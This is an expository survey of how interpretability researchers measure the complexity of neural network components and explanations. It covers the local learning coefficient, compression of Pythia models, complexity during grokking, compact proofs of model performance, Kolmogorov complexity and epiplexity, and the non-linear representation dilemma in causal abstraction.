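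A low LLC also isn't enough to determine what a head does. The head may follow a simple procedure or do nothing, since a head whose weights have no effect on the loss has an LLC of zero. Heads with similar LLCs can also behave differently. Two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs at the end of training, but on computer code one had a clearly higher LLC, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. To check, Wang and colleagues removed each head and looked at the text where predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these passages contained more punctuation and special characters.

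A high LLC can also be misleading. A head that has memorised thousands of sequences takes many bits to describe, but a person could understand any one of them at a glance. The same is true of the table of token pairs that Gao and colleagues left out of their sparsity limit.

The refined LLC was most useful for suggesting where to look for a change in the heads, but showing what had changed required an intervention. Wang and colleagues measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only the simpler multigrams. Late in training, the LLC of the first layer's multigram heads fell sharply on this text, although removing those heads still damaged the prediction of multigrams. They guessed that the heads had stopped predicting some simple sequences and begun to pass information to heads in the second layer. To test this, they cut off the input from these heads to a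 second-layer head that matches brackets. For nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the point in training when they expected the change. For brackets that were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training.

### Quantising and factorising language models

If the LLC measures description length, a model with a higher LLC should be harder to compress. Quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited set of values, is a direct test. For a model with d weights and a permitted rise in loss of ε, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* derives a requirement of roughly

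$$b=\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

bits per weight. The argument is informal. It checks that a cell of the rounding grid has no more volume than the low-loss region, but a cell could pass this check and still have the wrong shape to fit inside.

The experiments used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at intervals during training. For each saved model, the researchers found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. This limit is generous, since a rise of 0.5 multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 0.61. Over a large part of training, the number of levels rose linearly with the estimated LLC ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). Other limits gave curves of a similar shape.

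The fit is less impressive than it looks. The researchers fitted the lines without some of the saved models, and they dropped everything after step 90,000 because training appeared to have become unstable. More importantly, both the LLC and the number of levels rise steadily during training in most of these models. Plotting the levels against the training step gives much the same curves as plotting them against the LLC. Anything else that grew smoothly during training would also have correlated well with compressibility. A stronger test would compare models trained for equally long but with different LLCs.

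The results for other kinds of compression are looser:

- Factorisation replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, cut down to its 100 strongest directions, takes 200,100 numbers instead of a million. Models with a higher LLC mostly had to keep a larger share of their weights, but for the largest model this share levelled off late in training while the LLC went on rising.
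- Models with a higher LLC generally tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. With noise of the same size for every weight, the pattern was less clear.
- When the researchers removed attention heads at random and retrained the model, the loss curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

These experiments tested whole models, so they support the refined LLC of a single head only indirectly. They also show that a low LLC can be a sign of too little training, because the Pythia models with the lowest values were mostly the ones that had learned least.

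### Complexity during grokking

Complexity doesn't always rise as a network learns. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and performs badly on new ones, then much later starts getting new ones right quite suddenly. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tracked the complexity of small transformers through this change in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. The task was arithmetic modulo 113, and the networks trained on 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible problems for each operation.

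DeMoss and colleagues measured complexity by compressing the weights into a file. The compressed size of the raw weights is a poor measure because most of the file is random noise left over from the starting values and from training. They therefore simplified each network first, replacing its weight matrices with lower-rank approximations where this saved space and then rounding the numbers. They searched automatically for the combination of approximation and rounding that gave the smallest file while changing the loss by less than a fixed amount. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

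The file size rose while the networks memorised, then fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without a complexity penalty stayed near the peak and never generalised. The pattern held for several limits on how much the loss could change.

The measured rise and fall in complexity depended on the compression method. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the raw weights, the complexity curve was almost flat. When they only rounded the weights, the files were about twice as large, and for addition and subtraction the rise and fall did not appear in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. A researcher with a weaker compressor could have concluded that complexity doesn't change during grokking. The fall in the main experiment may also be partly a result of the experimental design, because training penalised the effective rank of the weight matrices and the compressor makes low-rank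 matrices smaller.

A standard formula uses the size of a model's description to guarantee a level of performance on new examples, but even the smallest files were too large for the guarantee to be useful. DeMoss and colleagues attribute this to large networks and little data. Changes in file size are therefore more informative than the size itself.

Grokking is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use complexity as a guide to understanding, because complexity falls when a rule replaces memorised answers. But the rule may still be hard to recognise, like the Fourier transform in Sharkey and colleagues' example of modular addition. DeMoss and colleagues did not work out which method their networks had learned. Their measure could help a researcher decide when to start looking for a rule, but not identify it.

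### Error correction and short programs

So far, a low LLC has meant a short description of the weights. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who also worked on both of the LLC papers discussed above, argues in *Simple versus Short* (2024) that a network with a low LLC need not be carrying out a short program.

His example is a universal computer that reads a program from a tape and sometimes misreads a symbol. The parameters are the probabilities of misreading each symbol. If a single misreading changes the output, that symbol contributes 1/2 to the LLC, like the weight with a loss of $w^2$. If the program still gives the right answer after up to s misreadings of the symbol, small error probabilities do much less damage. Murfet shows that such a symbol contributes at most

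$$\frac{1}{s+2}.$$

Running a program's calculation three times and taking a majority vote can protect it from errors. Suppose the original program has 100 symbols and the voting instructions add 20. If the symbols' contributions add up, the original has an LLC of 50, or 1/2 per symbol. With voting, each of the original 100 symbols can be misread once without changing the result, so it contributes at most 1/3. The 20 new symbols add 10, so the longer program has a lower LLC, at most 33.3 + 10 = 43.3.

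In his post, Murfet leaves open whether training neural networks favours error correction, but he suggests that "backup heads", which take over when another attention head fails, may be a sign of it. Backup heads add parts that a person has to understand, but they also make the loss less sensitive to the head they protect. That head could then have a low LLC even if its job is complicated.

One reader of *Simple versus Short* objected that statisticians already understand Bayesian inference as a preference for short descriptions, with some caveats for neural networks. The post argues that the classical result covers only models in which every parameter matters separately, so it shouldn't be assumed to extend to neural networks. Murfet had also warned against linking the LLC to description length until someone proved a connection, and he later agreed that *Compressibility Measures Complexity*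 had helped prove one. The proof does not remove his objection, because it shows that a low LLC means a short message in a code based on the network's weight space, whereas his example concerns program length.

### The dispute over generalisation

Some advocates of singular learning theory used it to explain why neural networks do well on new data. In theory, given enough data, Bayesian learning favours settings with a low LLC. The explanation also assumes that these settings correspond to simple functions, and that simple functions are more likely to be right. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects to the first assumption because the theory does not show that a low LLC goes with a simple function.

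Skalse's example is a learning machine with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree at most four to the single data point (1, 1). The constant function 1 is intuitively the simplest fit, but Skalse argues that the machine's design gives $x^4$ the lowest LLC. Murfet was at first unsure about this ranking, but he accepted that someone could build a machine with this property. Even a machine with one parameter can have it. Suppose the machine computes the constant function at $w = 0$, where the excess loss grows as $w^2$, and $x^4$ at $w = 1$, where it grows as $(w-1)^4$. The LLC is then 1/2 for the constant function and 1/4 for $x^4$, purely because of how the designer made the functions depend on the parameter.

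In the discussion below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet said he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data points can generalise at all. He agreed that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet still sees progress, because the theory reduces that question to why the LLC of networks trained on natural data is low. Skalse thinks it would be more productive to study how weights map to functions, since he believes far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones.

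Skalse also objects that the theory's main results hold in the limit of infinite data, where generalisation is no longer puzzling. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a later forum post, argues that with finite data the theory's approximations could be badly wrong in a network with many weights, possibly with an error that grows exponentially with the number of weights. Other participants expected the approximations to work for realistic networks and wanted experiments to settle the matter.

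By the end of the exchange, Skalse called his polynomial machine "pathological" and said that a low LLC is almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks. The attention heads that Wang and colleagues studied fit that expectation. But the expectation is an assumption about neural networks and does not follow from the mathematics of the LLC.

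## Proof length as a measure of understanding

The LLC and circuit size both score part of a network, which a researcher still has to explain. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score the explanation itself in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, then measure the length of the proof and how close the bound is to the true accuracy. A good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound.

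### From an explanation to a proof

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads the network's weights and computes a number b. The second is a general argument, written on paper, that b can never exceed the network's true accuracy $\bar s$, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves that

$$\bar s \ge b .$$

The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because the written argument is short by comparison. The tightness of the bound is $b/\bar s$.

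At one extreme, the program runs the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but the proof is as long as it can be. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, but the bound is useless. A partial check doesn't require understanding either. If the program runs the network on half of the possible inputs and it gets them all right, its accuracy is at least 50%. On this approach, an explanation is useful if it gives a better bound than brute force does for the same amount of computation.

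A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of a network take the worst values they could. The ablations discussed earlier were less strict. Gao and colleagues replaced unused activations with their averages, and VPD's adversary had a limited number of steps to find a damaging combination.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward layer. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

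The attention head finds the largest number by attending more to larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest stands out even when another is close to it. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about one sequence in 7,000 contains no larger number. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number past the head to the output.

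A brute-force proof becomes impractical as sequences grow. With the numbers 0 to 9 and sequences of length four, there are $10^4 = 10{,}000$ cases. Each extra position multiplies this by 10, so sequences of length 20 give $10^{20}$ cases.

The first step towards a shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Roughly speaking, a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them could alone. Gross and colleagues prove, for example, that the network must get the sequence 3, 7, 2, 5 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. These also end in 5 and have 7 as their largest number, but their remaining places contain only copies of 7 and of one other number from the original sequence.

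The program therefore only has to check sequences with a largest number, a last number and at most one other number. For the numbers 0 to 9 and length four, this leaves 760 cases instead of 10,000 if the program assumes the worst order each time. For length 20, it leaves 6,040 instead of $10^{20}$. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

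### What each further insight saves

To shorten the proof further, the program has to stop checking every combination of three numbers. It can do this because attention depends mainly on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. The program can then cover all the numbers well below the largest with a single check that assumes the worst case among them. It counts a sequence as an error if the second-largest number is too close to the largest, even when the network gets the sequence right.

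The program can also simplify the table of how much attention each number receives. This table is very nearly a rank-one matrix, and its main direction represents size. That direction is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so the program can compute its effect exactly and bound the effect of the rest.

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 variants of the shorter proofs. The table lists some of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

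| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also treating attention as nearly rank one | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper check of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of sixteen lowers the bound to 70.2%. The rank-one description of attention doesn't shorten the proof at this size, partly because the program still has to multiply out the matrices that do the copying. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to check those matrices with less computation, and they suspect this is because they don't understand how the matrices copy.

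The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, far more than anyone could perform. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Does a shorter proof contain more understanding?

Gross and colleagues report that shorter proofs seem to require and provide more understanding. They measure understanding by a proof's unexplained dimensionality, the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. Brute force treats the network as a black box that returns 64 numbers for each of its $64^4$ possible inputs, so it leaves $64^4\times 64=2^{30}$ (about a billion) values unexplained. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000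 and 8,000.

This measure counts the values that the program has to check one by one. Some correlation with proof length is close to automatic, because checking these values is what makes a proof long. Among the shortest proofs, even this correlation disappears. Treating attention as nearly rank one halves the unexplained dimensionality of the proof that groups small numbers, but doubles the number of operations.

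The researchers' attempts to shorten a proof provide better evidence. Their trouble with the copying matrices suggests that a short proof does need understanding. One proof also provided a little understanding. Replacing the direct path's effect with its average over all possible last numbers hardly changed the bound, so the effect can't depend much on which number comes last. But Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

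### Does a more faithful explanation give a tighter bound?

They also found that the bound tends to be tighter when the explanation is more faithful to the network. They compared the 151 networks while holding the proof strategy fixed. The explanation that attention has a single "size" direction fits a network better the more that direction dominates the next one. In the strategy with the clearest trend, this fit accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound. For longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, the figure is between 22% and 42%.

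Knowing which parts of the network vary together can also tighten a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose the network's margin of victory is the sum of two parts. When some number y is 0, the parts are 10 and 0, and when y is 1, they are 0 and 10. The margin is always 10. A program that finds the minimum of each part separately and adds them gets 0, because the two minimums occur at different values of y. A program that uses the fact that the second part depends almost entirely on y can move most of that part into the first before taking the minimum. This trick raises the guarantee from the proof that groups small numbers from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

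Across all the strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Strategies that use more understanding also compress more, and compression usually loses information. A loose bound is therefore a sign of a poor explanation only if it is looser than the bounds from other proofs of similar length.

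### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify what they call structureless noise as the main obstacle. After they subtract everything they can explain from a weight matrix, small numbers with no visible pattern remain. These numbers have little effect in practice because they mostly cancel out, but the proof has to show that they cancel out.

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices, with 32 dimensions at each of the three places where they join. Each score is thus a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. If the leftover errors had random signs and similar sizes, their products would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about $\sqrt{32{,}768}\approx 181$ times the size of one term. A program that uses only the sizes of the errors must allow for a total of 32,768 times one term, which is about 181 times the typical total.

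Something like this happened when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee. Multiplying the matrices together first avoids the problem but makes the proof longer. In larger networks, nonlinear steps between the matrices prevent this multiplication.

They speculate that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a network could follow a simple rule that people fully understand and still have no short proof. Proof length would then reflect the untidiness of the weights as much as the rule.

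In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Gross said that "essentially all" of a proof goes into such errors. His main example was a later project on networks that compute group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. Proving that an idealised version of the network gives the right answer took very little computation. Nearly all the work went into showing that the real network was close enough to the ideal.

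Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. A complete account would have to explain both the processes of growth and why nothing in the body acts as a deadly poison. Interpretability researchers usually explain the behaviour that occurs and don't try to rule out everything that could have interfered with it. One remedy would be to retrain networks to contain less noise. Another would be to give up worst-case guarantees and estimate how the errors typically combine.

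### Modular addition as numerical integration

The networks that pick the largest number have no feed-forward layer, where a network does much of its nonlinear processing. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder case of transformers that have this layer, using models that add two numbers a and b modulo 59.

Researchers already knew most of the method the network uses to add two numbers. It places each number at an angle on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and averages the two positions. The average points halfway between the two angles, so doubling its angle gives the angle of the sum. The feed-forward layer does the doubling, but researchers had established this only by running every possible input, which counts as no understanding under the proof approach.

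Yip and colleagues found that the layer estimates an integral, the area under a curve. Each of its 512 neurons has its own angle φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area. With infinitely many neurons, the total for a possible answer c would be

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The formula also accounts for a pattern in the weights: the angle at which each neuron writes its output is almost exactly twice the angle at which it reads its input.

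To check this explanation, a program has to prove an upper limit on the difference between the 512 rectangles and the true area. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the curve stays close to the top of each narrow rectangle. The check needs only one pass over the neurons and covers every pair of inputs. It guarantees an error of at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is between 3% and 5%.

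The guaranteed bound on the error is valid but 11 to 16 times too large. Yip and colleagues explain that some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and they don't know how to prove with little computation that these errors cancel. The bound also applies only to the output of one layer, not to the accuracy of the whole network. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. In those 100, the actual error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies, and the median bound for these frequencies was 40%.

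This study supports the link between short proofs and understanding better than the first one does, because the researchers developed a new account of the layer while looking for a check that takes less compute. Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck while shortening a proof, he found something he had only thought he understood. The loose bound on the integral is one example, since nobody has explained why the network's choice of rectangles works as well as it does.

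Proving that a rule works is much easier than proving that a trained network follows it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks for modular addition, built from square waves and cosines, almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. A compact proof for a trained network would also have to account for the difference between its weights and the ideal ones.

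### Language models

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by any method, since the proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity. Applying compact proofs to a language model is much harder. In early 2025, Gross was advising a project that used crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on the activations of all layers at once. The idea was to assume that features don't interact, then measure how far each pair violates that assumption.

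The number of model runs needed to check every pair of features is about the square of the number of features. With 10,000 features, that is 100 million runs, so the proof could take fewer runs than brute force only on a dataset with more than 100 million inputs. In the interview, Gross and Filan did not settle whether the method would save any computation. Gross expected the resulting bounds to be worthless unless there were nearly as many features as data points. The project's practical aim was therefore to find out which interactions a crosscoder misses, without completing a proof.

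Gross thought that crosscoders and Braun and colleagues' parameter decomposition suited the approach best, because both are meant to explain a whole network on a whole dataset. An SAE for a single layer, such as those Ayonrinde and colleagues choose by description length, does little to shorten a proof because it leaves out how the layers interact. Gross did not expect compact proofs about deployed models unless developers first retrain them to be easier to interpret. The exception would be proofs that amount to running the model and skipping nearly identical inputs, such as the same text with a word capitalised differently. He was more hopeful about high-stakes uses where developers would accept the drawbacks of changing the model.

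### A short proof that explains little

A reader may learn almost nothing from a proof that is short and valid. The cubic proof is nearly an example. It accounts for most of the reduction in length, but it checks by enumeration how the head distributes its attention and what the head copies. According to Gross, the only insight it needs is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. A reader would learn that the network is right at least 95% of the time, but not that it gives larger numbers more attention. The proofs that use this fact are 8 to 16 times shorter, but their bounds are much looser.

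Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting only the program's arithmetic, because the written argument is too short to affect the total. But readers learn from the written argument, and two proofs could have the same operation count even if only one of their arguments helps a reader understand the network. The count also excludes the work of finding a proof, so a program could rely on a long list of numbers that a computer found by search and that nobody can interpret.

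Gross argues for the measure on the grounds that it is hard to cheat. An automated system might produce plausible labels for neurons without anyone knowing how far to trust them, but a short proof with a tight bound must have used some real regularity in the network. He suggests that people could then read the proof to learn what matters most in the computation, or have another automated process translate it into intuitions. Even the shorter proofs for picking the largest of four numbers take about two million operations, so readers would depend on the written argument or the translation, and proof length doesn't measure how clear either of those is.

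## How the measure depends on the language of description

Every measure discussed so far is a length in some language. Gross and colleagues count arithmetic operations, Gao and colleagues count edges between neurons, and the LLC corresponds to a code based on the volume of a network's weight space. A component could be very short in one of these languages and very long in the concepts that people use. The network that learned modular addition is a mild example. Its method is short when described in terms of waves, but researchers recognised it only in retrospect.

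### The translation constant

The usual argument is that the choice of language hardly matters, because switching languages changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest program) by at most a constant. Rao (2025) builds a theory of explanation on this result in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao counts a function as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most some threshold, and argues that the constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions.

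But the constant can matter a great deal for simple functions, which are the ones that fall below a threshold. Suppose language A has a 20-bit instruction for addition by carrying but takes 320 bits to describe addition by waves, and in language B the lengths are reversed. The 300-bit difference is only 0.03% of a million-bit description, but for a component that only adds, it determines which method counts as simple.

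We can be sure that a component x is simpler than y in both languages only if their lengths in A differ by more than 2c. Switching to B could add up to c bits to x and remove up to c bits from y, so a gap of that size guarantees

$$K_B(x)\le K_A(x)+c<K_A(y)-c\le K_B(y).$$

With c = 300, the gap has to exceed 600 bits. The edges of Gao and colleagues' quote circuit hold at most 288 bits in total.

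The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a similar doubt about arguments that training favours AI systems with simple goals, because it isn't clear to him when the constant matters to them. He suspects that many discussions assume "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is objective and that different measures all track it imperfectly. Different measures often agree, but he points out that this could have many explanations. He often prefers to count the parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm, which avoids translating the algorithm into an arbitrary programming language. This makes sense for predicting what training will produce, because training has to work with those parameters. The same count may be a poor guide to what people can understand, since a human reader doesn't have to work with them.

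### A short program for perfect chess

A description can also be short and in a language that people read easily without helping them. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical program that plays perfect chess. The program writes out every possible game as a branching tree and labels each final position with its result. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the best result available to the player whose turn it is. This produces a giant lookup table with a best move for every position. No computer could finish this computation, since there are already 8,902 ways to play the first three moves. But the program takes only a paragraph to describe, so the table has a low Kolmogorov complexity.

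Someone who has read the program knows how it fills in every entry, but not why a particular knight move wins. The only explanation in the program is that the move came out best in a search through far more continuations than anyone could follow.

In a simpler game than chess, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces three counters loses, because either move leaves one or two for the opponent to take. The same is true of every other multiple of three, so the winning strategy is to leave the opponent a multiple of three each time. With 30 counters, a program that writes out the whole game tree has to go through 1,346,269 possible games, while applying the rule takes one division. The program and the rule are both short, but only the rule is quick to follow and gives a reason for each move, and nobody has found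 such a rule for chess.

Kolmogorov complexity can also be high for reasons that don't matter to a reader. As a comment on the post points out, a chess position may have several winning moves. The table has a short description if the program always picks the first winning move in alphabetical order, but if it picks at random, the shortest description has to include all the random choices and is enormous. Both tables give perfect play, and a chess player would probably find them equally hard to understand.

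Compact proofs avoid part of this problem because they count operations, so a brute-force proof is long even though its program is short.

### Limits from algorithmic information theory

Rao's definition puts no limit on running time, so it would count perfect chess as interpretable at any threshold above the length of a program that plays it. The definition could also exclude the table of token pairs in Gao and colleagues' models, which is very long but easy to read. Rao's theorems therefore limit how short an explanation can be, but they limit understanding only if short programs are the ones people understand.

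One theorem states that an explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. If the two agreed everywhere, they would be the same function and have the same shortest program. The theorem alone doesn't show that the differences matter. A network might follow a simple rule except on one input in a million, where its answers fit no pattern. An explanation that left out the exceptions could be far shorter and almost always right.

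Applying the theorem to a particular network is also difficult, because it requires showing that the network's Kolmogorov complexity is high. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss Chaitin's theorem that every formal system of proof has a limit L, and that no one can prove within the system that a specific string has a complexity above L. They report that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes.

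Rao also finds that explanations of smooth functions, whose outputs change at a limited rate, grow exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. If an explanation divides each input's range into ten parts and lists one output for every combination, it needs 100 entries for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* cites a more encouraging result about functions that a computer can calculate efficiently. They break down into pieces that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of pieces grows much more slowly than exponentially. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold for one region of inputs.

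Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error. This conclusion again equates being interpretable to people with having a short program.

### Structure that a limited observer can extract

Finzi and colleagues change the measure itself by giving the observer a time limit. They consider only programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate samples like it, within T steps. Among these they choose the one that minimises a two-part code:

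$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The second term, evaluated at $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, or what still looks random to the observer.

A chess player with a realistic time limit cannot run the short program that searches every game. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a simple training algorithm. These generate its weights, so the weights have low Kolmogorov complexity once the random choices in training are fixed. Yet the weights contain megabytes of information about openings and tactics that nobody could work out from the rules in a reasonable time.

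The table compares the measures on three kinds of data. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short secret seed into a long string. Cryptographers believe that some generators produce strings that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses.

| Data | Kolmogorov complexity | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010101… | low | low | low |
| Fair coin tosses | high | high | low |
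| Output of a pseudorandom generator | low | high | low |

To find data with high epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so any rule takes 8 bits to specify, but rules can differ greatly in how much they leave an observer to learn. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, and the epiplexity was high.

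The measure also depends on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final board written either after the moves or before them. Predicting the board from the moves only requires playing them out, while recovering the moves from the board is much harder. With enough computing power, the models extracted more structure when the board came first, though more of the data also remained unpredictable. The two versions have the same Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant.

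Because nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up the training loss above its final value, much like the probing-based codes of Whitney and colleagues and of Donoway and colleagues. The more rigorous method counts the bits needed to guide a second network through training. The simpler method usually gives a value several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

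*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* suggests that epiplexity could model human readers better than standard complexity does, because people also have limited computing power. But nobody knows what T should be for a person or which programs a person can run, and the length of $P^*$ still depends on the programming language. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a component is easy to understand. A component that behaved like rule 30 would have low epiplexity because the observer could learn nothing about it. Finzi and colleagues designed the measure for choosing training data and did not use it to judge how well people understand a network.

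### Two dimensions for one layer

Practical measures can also disagree about the same activations. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of counting a layer's dimensions. The linear dimension is the number of straight directions needed to capture 99% of the variance in the activations. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the activations lie, even if that surface is curved. For example, a coiled spring has a linear dimension of three but an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it.

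They estimated the intrinsic dimension I from distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly over a small patch of the surface, the probability that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than r times as far away as its nearest is $r^{-I}$. For r = 2, this probability is one half on a line and about one in a thousand on a ten-dimensional surface.

Lee and colleagues generated 17-word sentences by filling 12 slots, such as a job, a colour and an animal, from lists of 50 words each. In one dataset, they chose every word independently, which gave 12 free choices per sentence. In three others, they tied neighbouring slots in groups of two, three or four, leaving six, four or three free choices. They also made a shuffled copy of each dataset by scrambling the words within every sentence. For each of the eight kinds of dataset, they generated five samples of 10,000 sentences.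 They estimated the complexity of the text by compressing it with gzip, a standard program that detects repeated strings without regard to meaning.

They then measured the activations at the last token in nine language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, while the linear dimension was in the thousands and grew with the width of the model. In seven models, the linear dimension had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 1.0 with the size of the compressed text. In the other two, the Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, the correlations were 0.47 and −0.50. The intrinsic dimension's correlations with compressed size were between −0.36 and 0.05.

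Shuffling the words raised the linear dimension but sharply lowered the intrinsic dimension. Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear dimension reflects the text's surface form and the intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. As further support, they found that shuffling first lowered the intrinsic dimension about 1,000 steps into training, just before the models began to improve quickly on language tests.

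The contrast is less clear-cut than the correlations suggest. In ordinary sentences, both dimensions rise with the number of free choices. The intrinsic dimension's overall correlation with gzip is near zero partly because shuffling makes the text harder to compress but lowers the intrinsic dimension. Shuffled sentences are also unlike anything in the training data, so the drop may reflect unfamiliarity as well as lost meaning.

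Whether such a layer counts as simple depends on which coordinates the reader can use. Linear probes and ordinary SAEs describe activations with straight directions, so the layer is complex in their language. Curved coordinates would give a much shorter description, but Lee and colleagues note that isolating and interpreting nonlinear features is still an open problem.

### Complexity hidden in the map

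A further problem with allowing curved coordinates is that the explanation can come from the map rather than from the network if the map is complicated enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for causal abstraction, a method of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers first learn a map that rewrites a layer's activations so that one group of coordinates stands for a variable in the algorithm. They then run the network on two inputs, copy that group's values from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

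Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
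- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the steps of the algorithm.

The second and third assumptions suggest how this is possible. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with it. The map can then select activations that make the network give the corresponding answer. The map now contains the algorithm's complexity, so a count of the steps in the explanation would not include it.

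The experiments went beyond the theorem by testing networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map it matched the algorithm nearly perfectly from the start. With a linear map, the match roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

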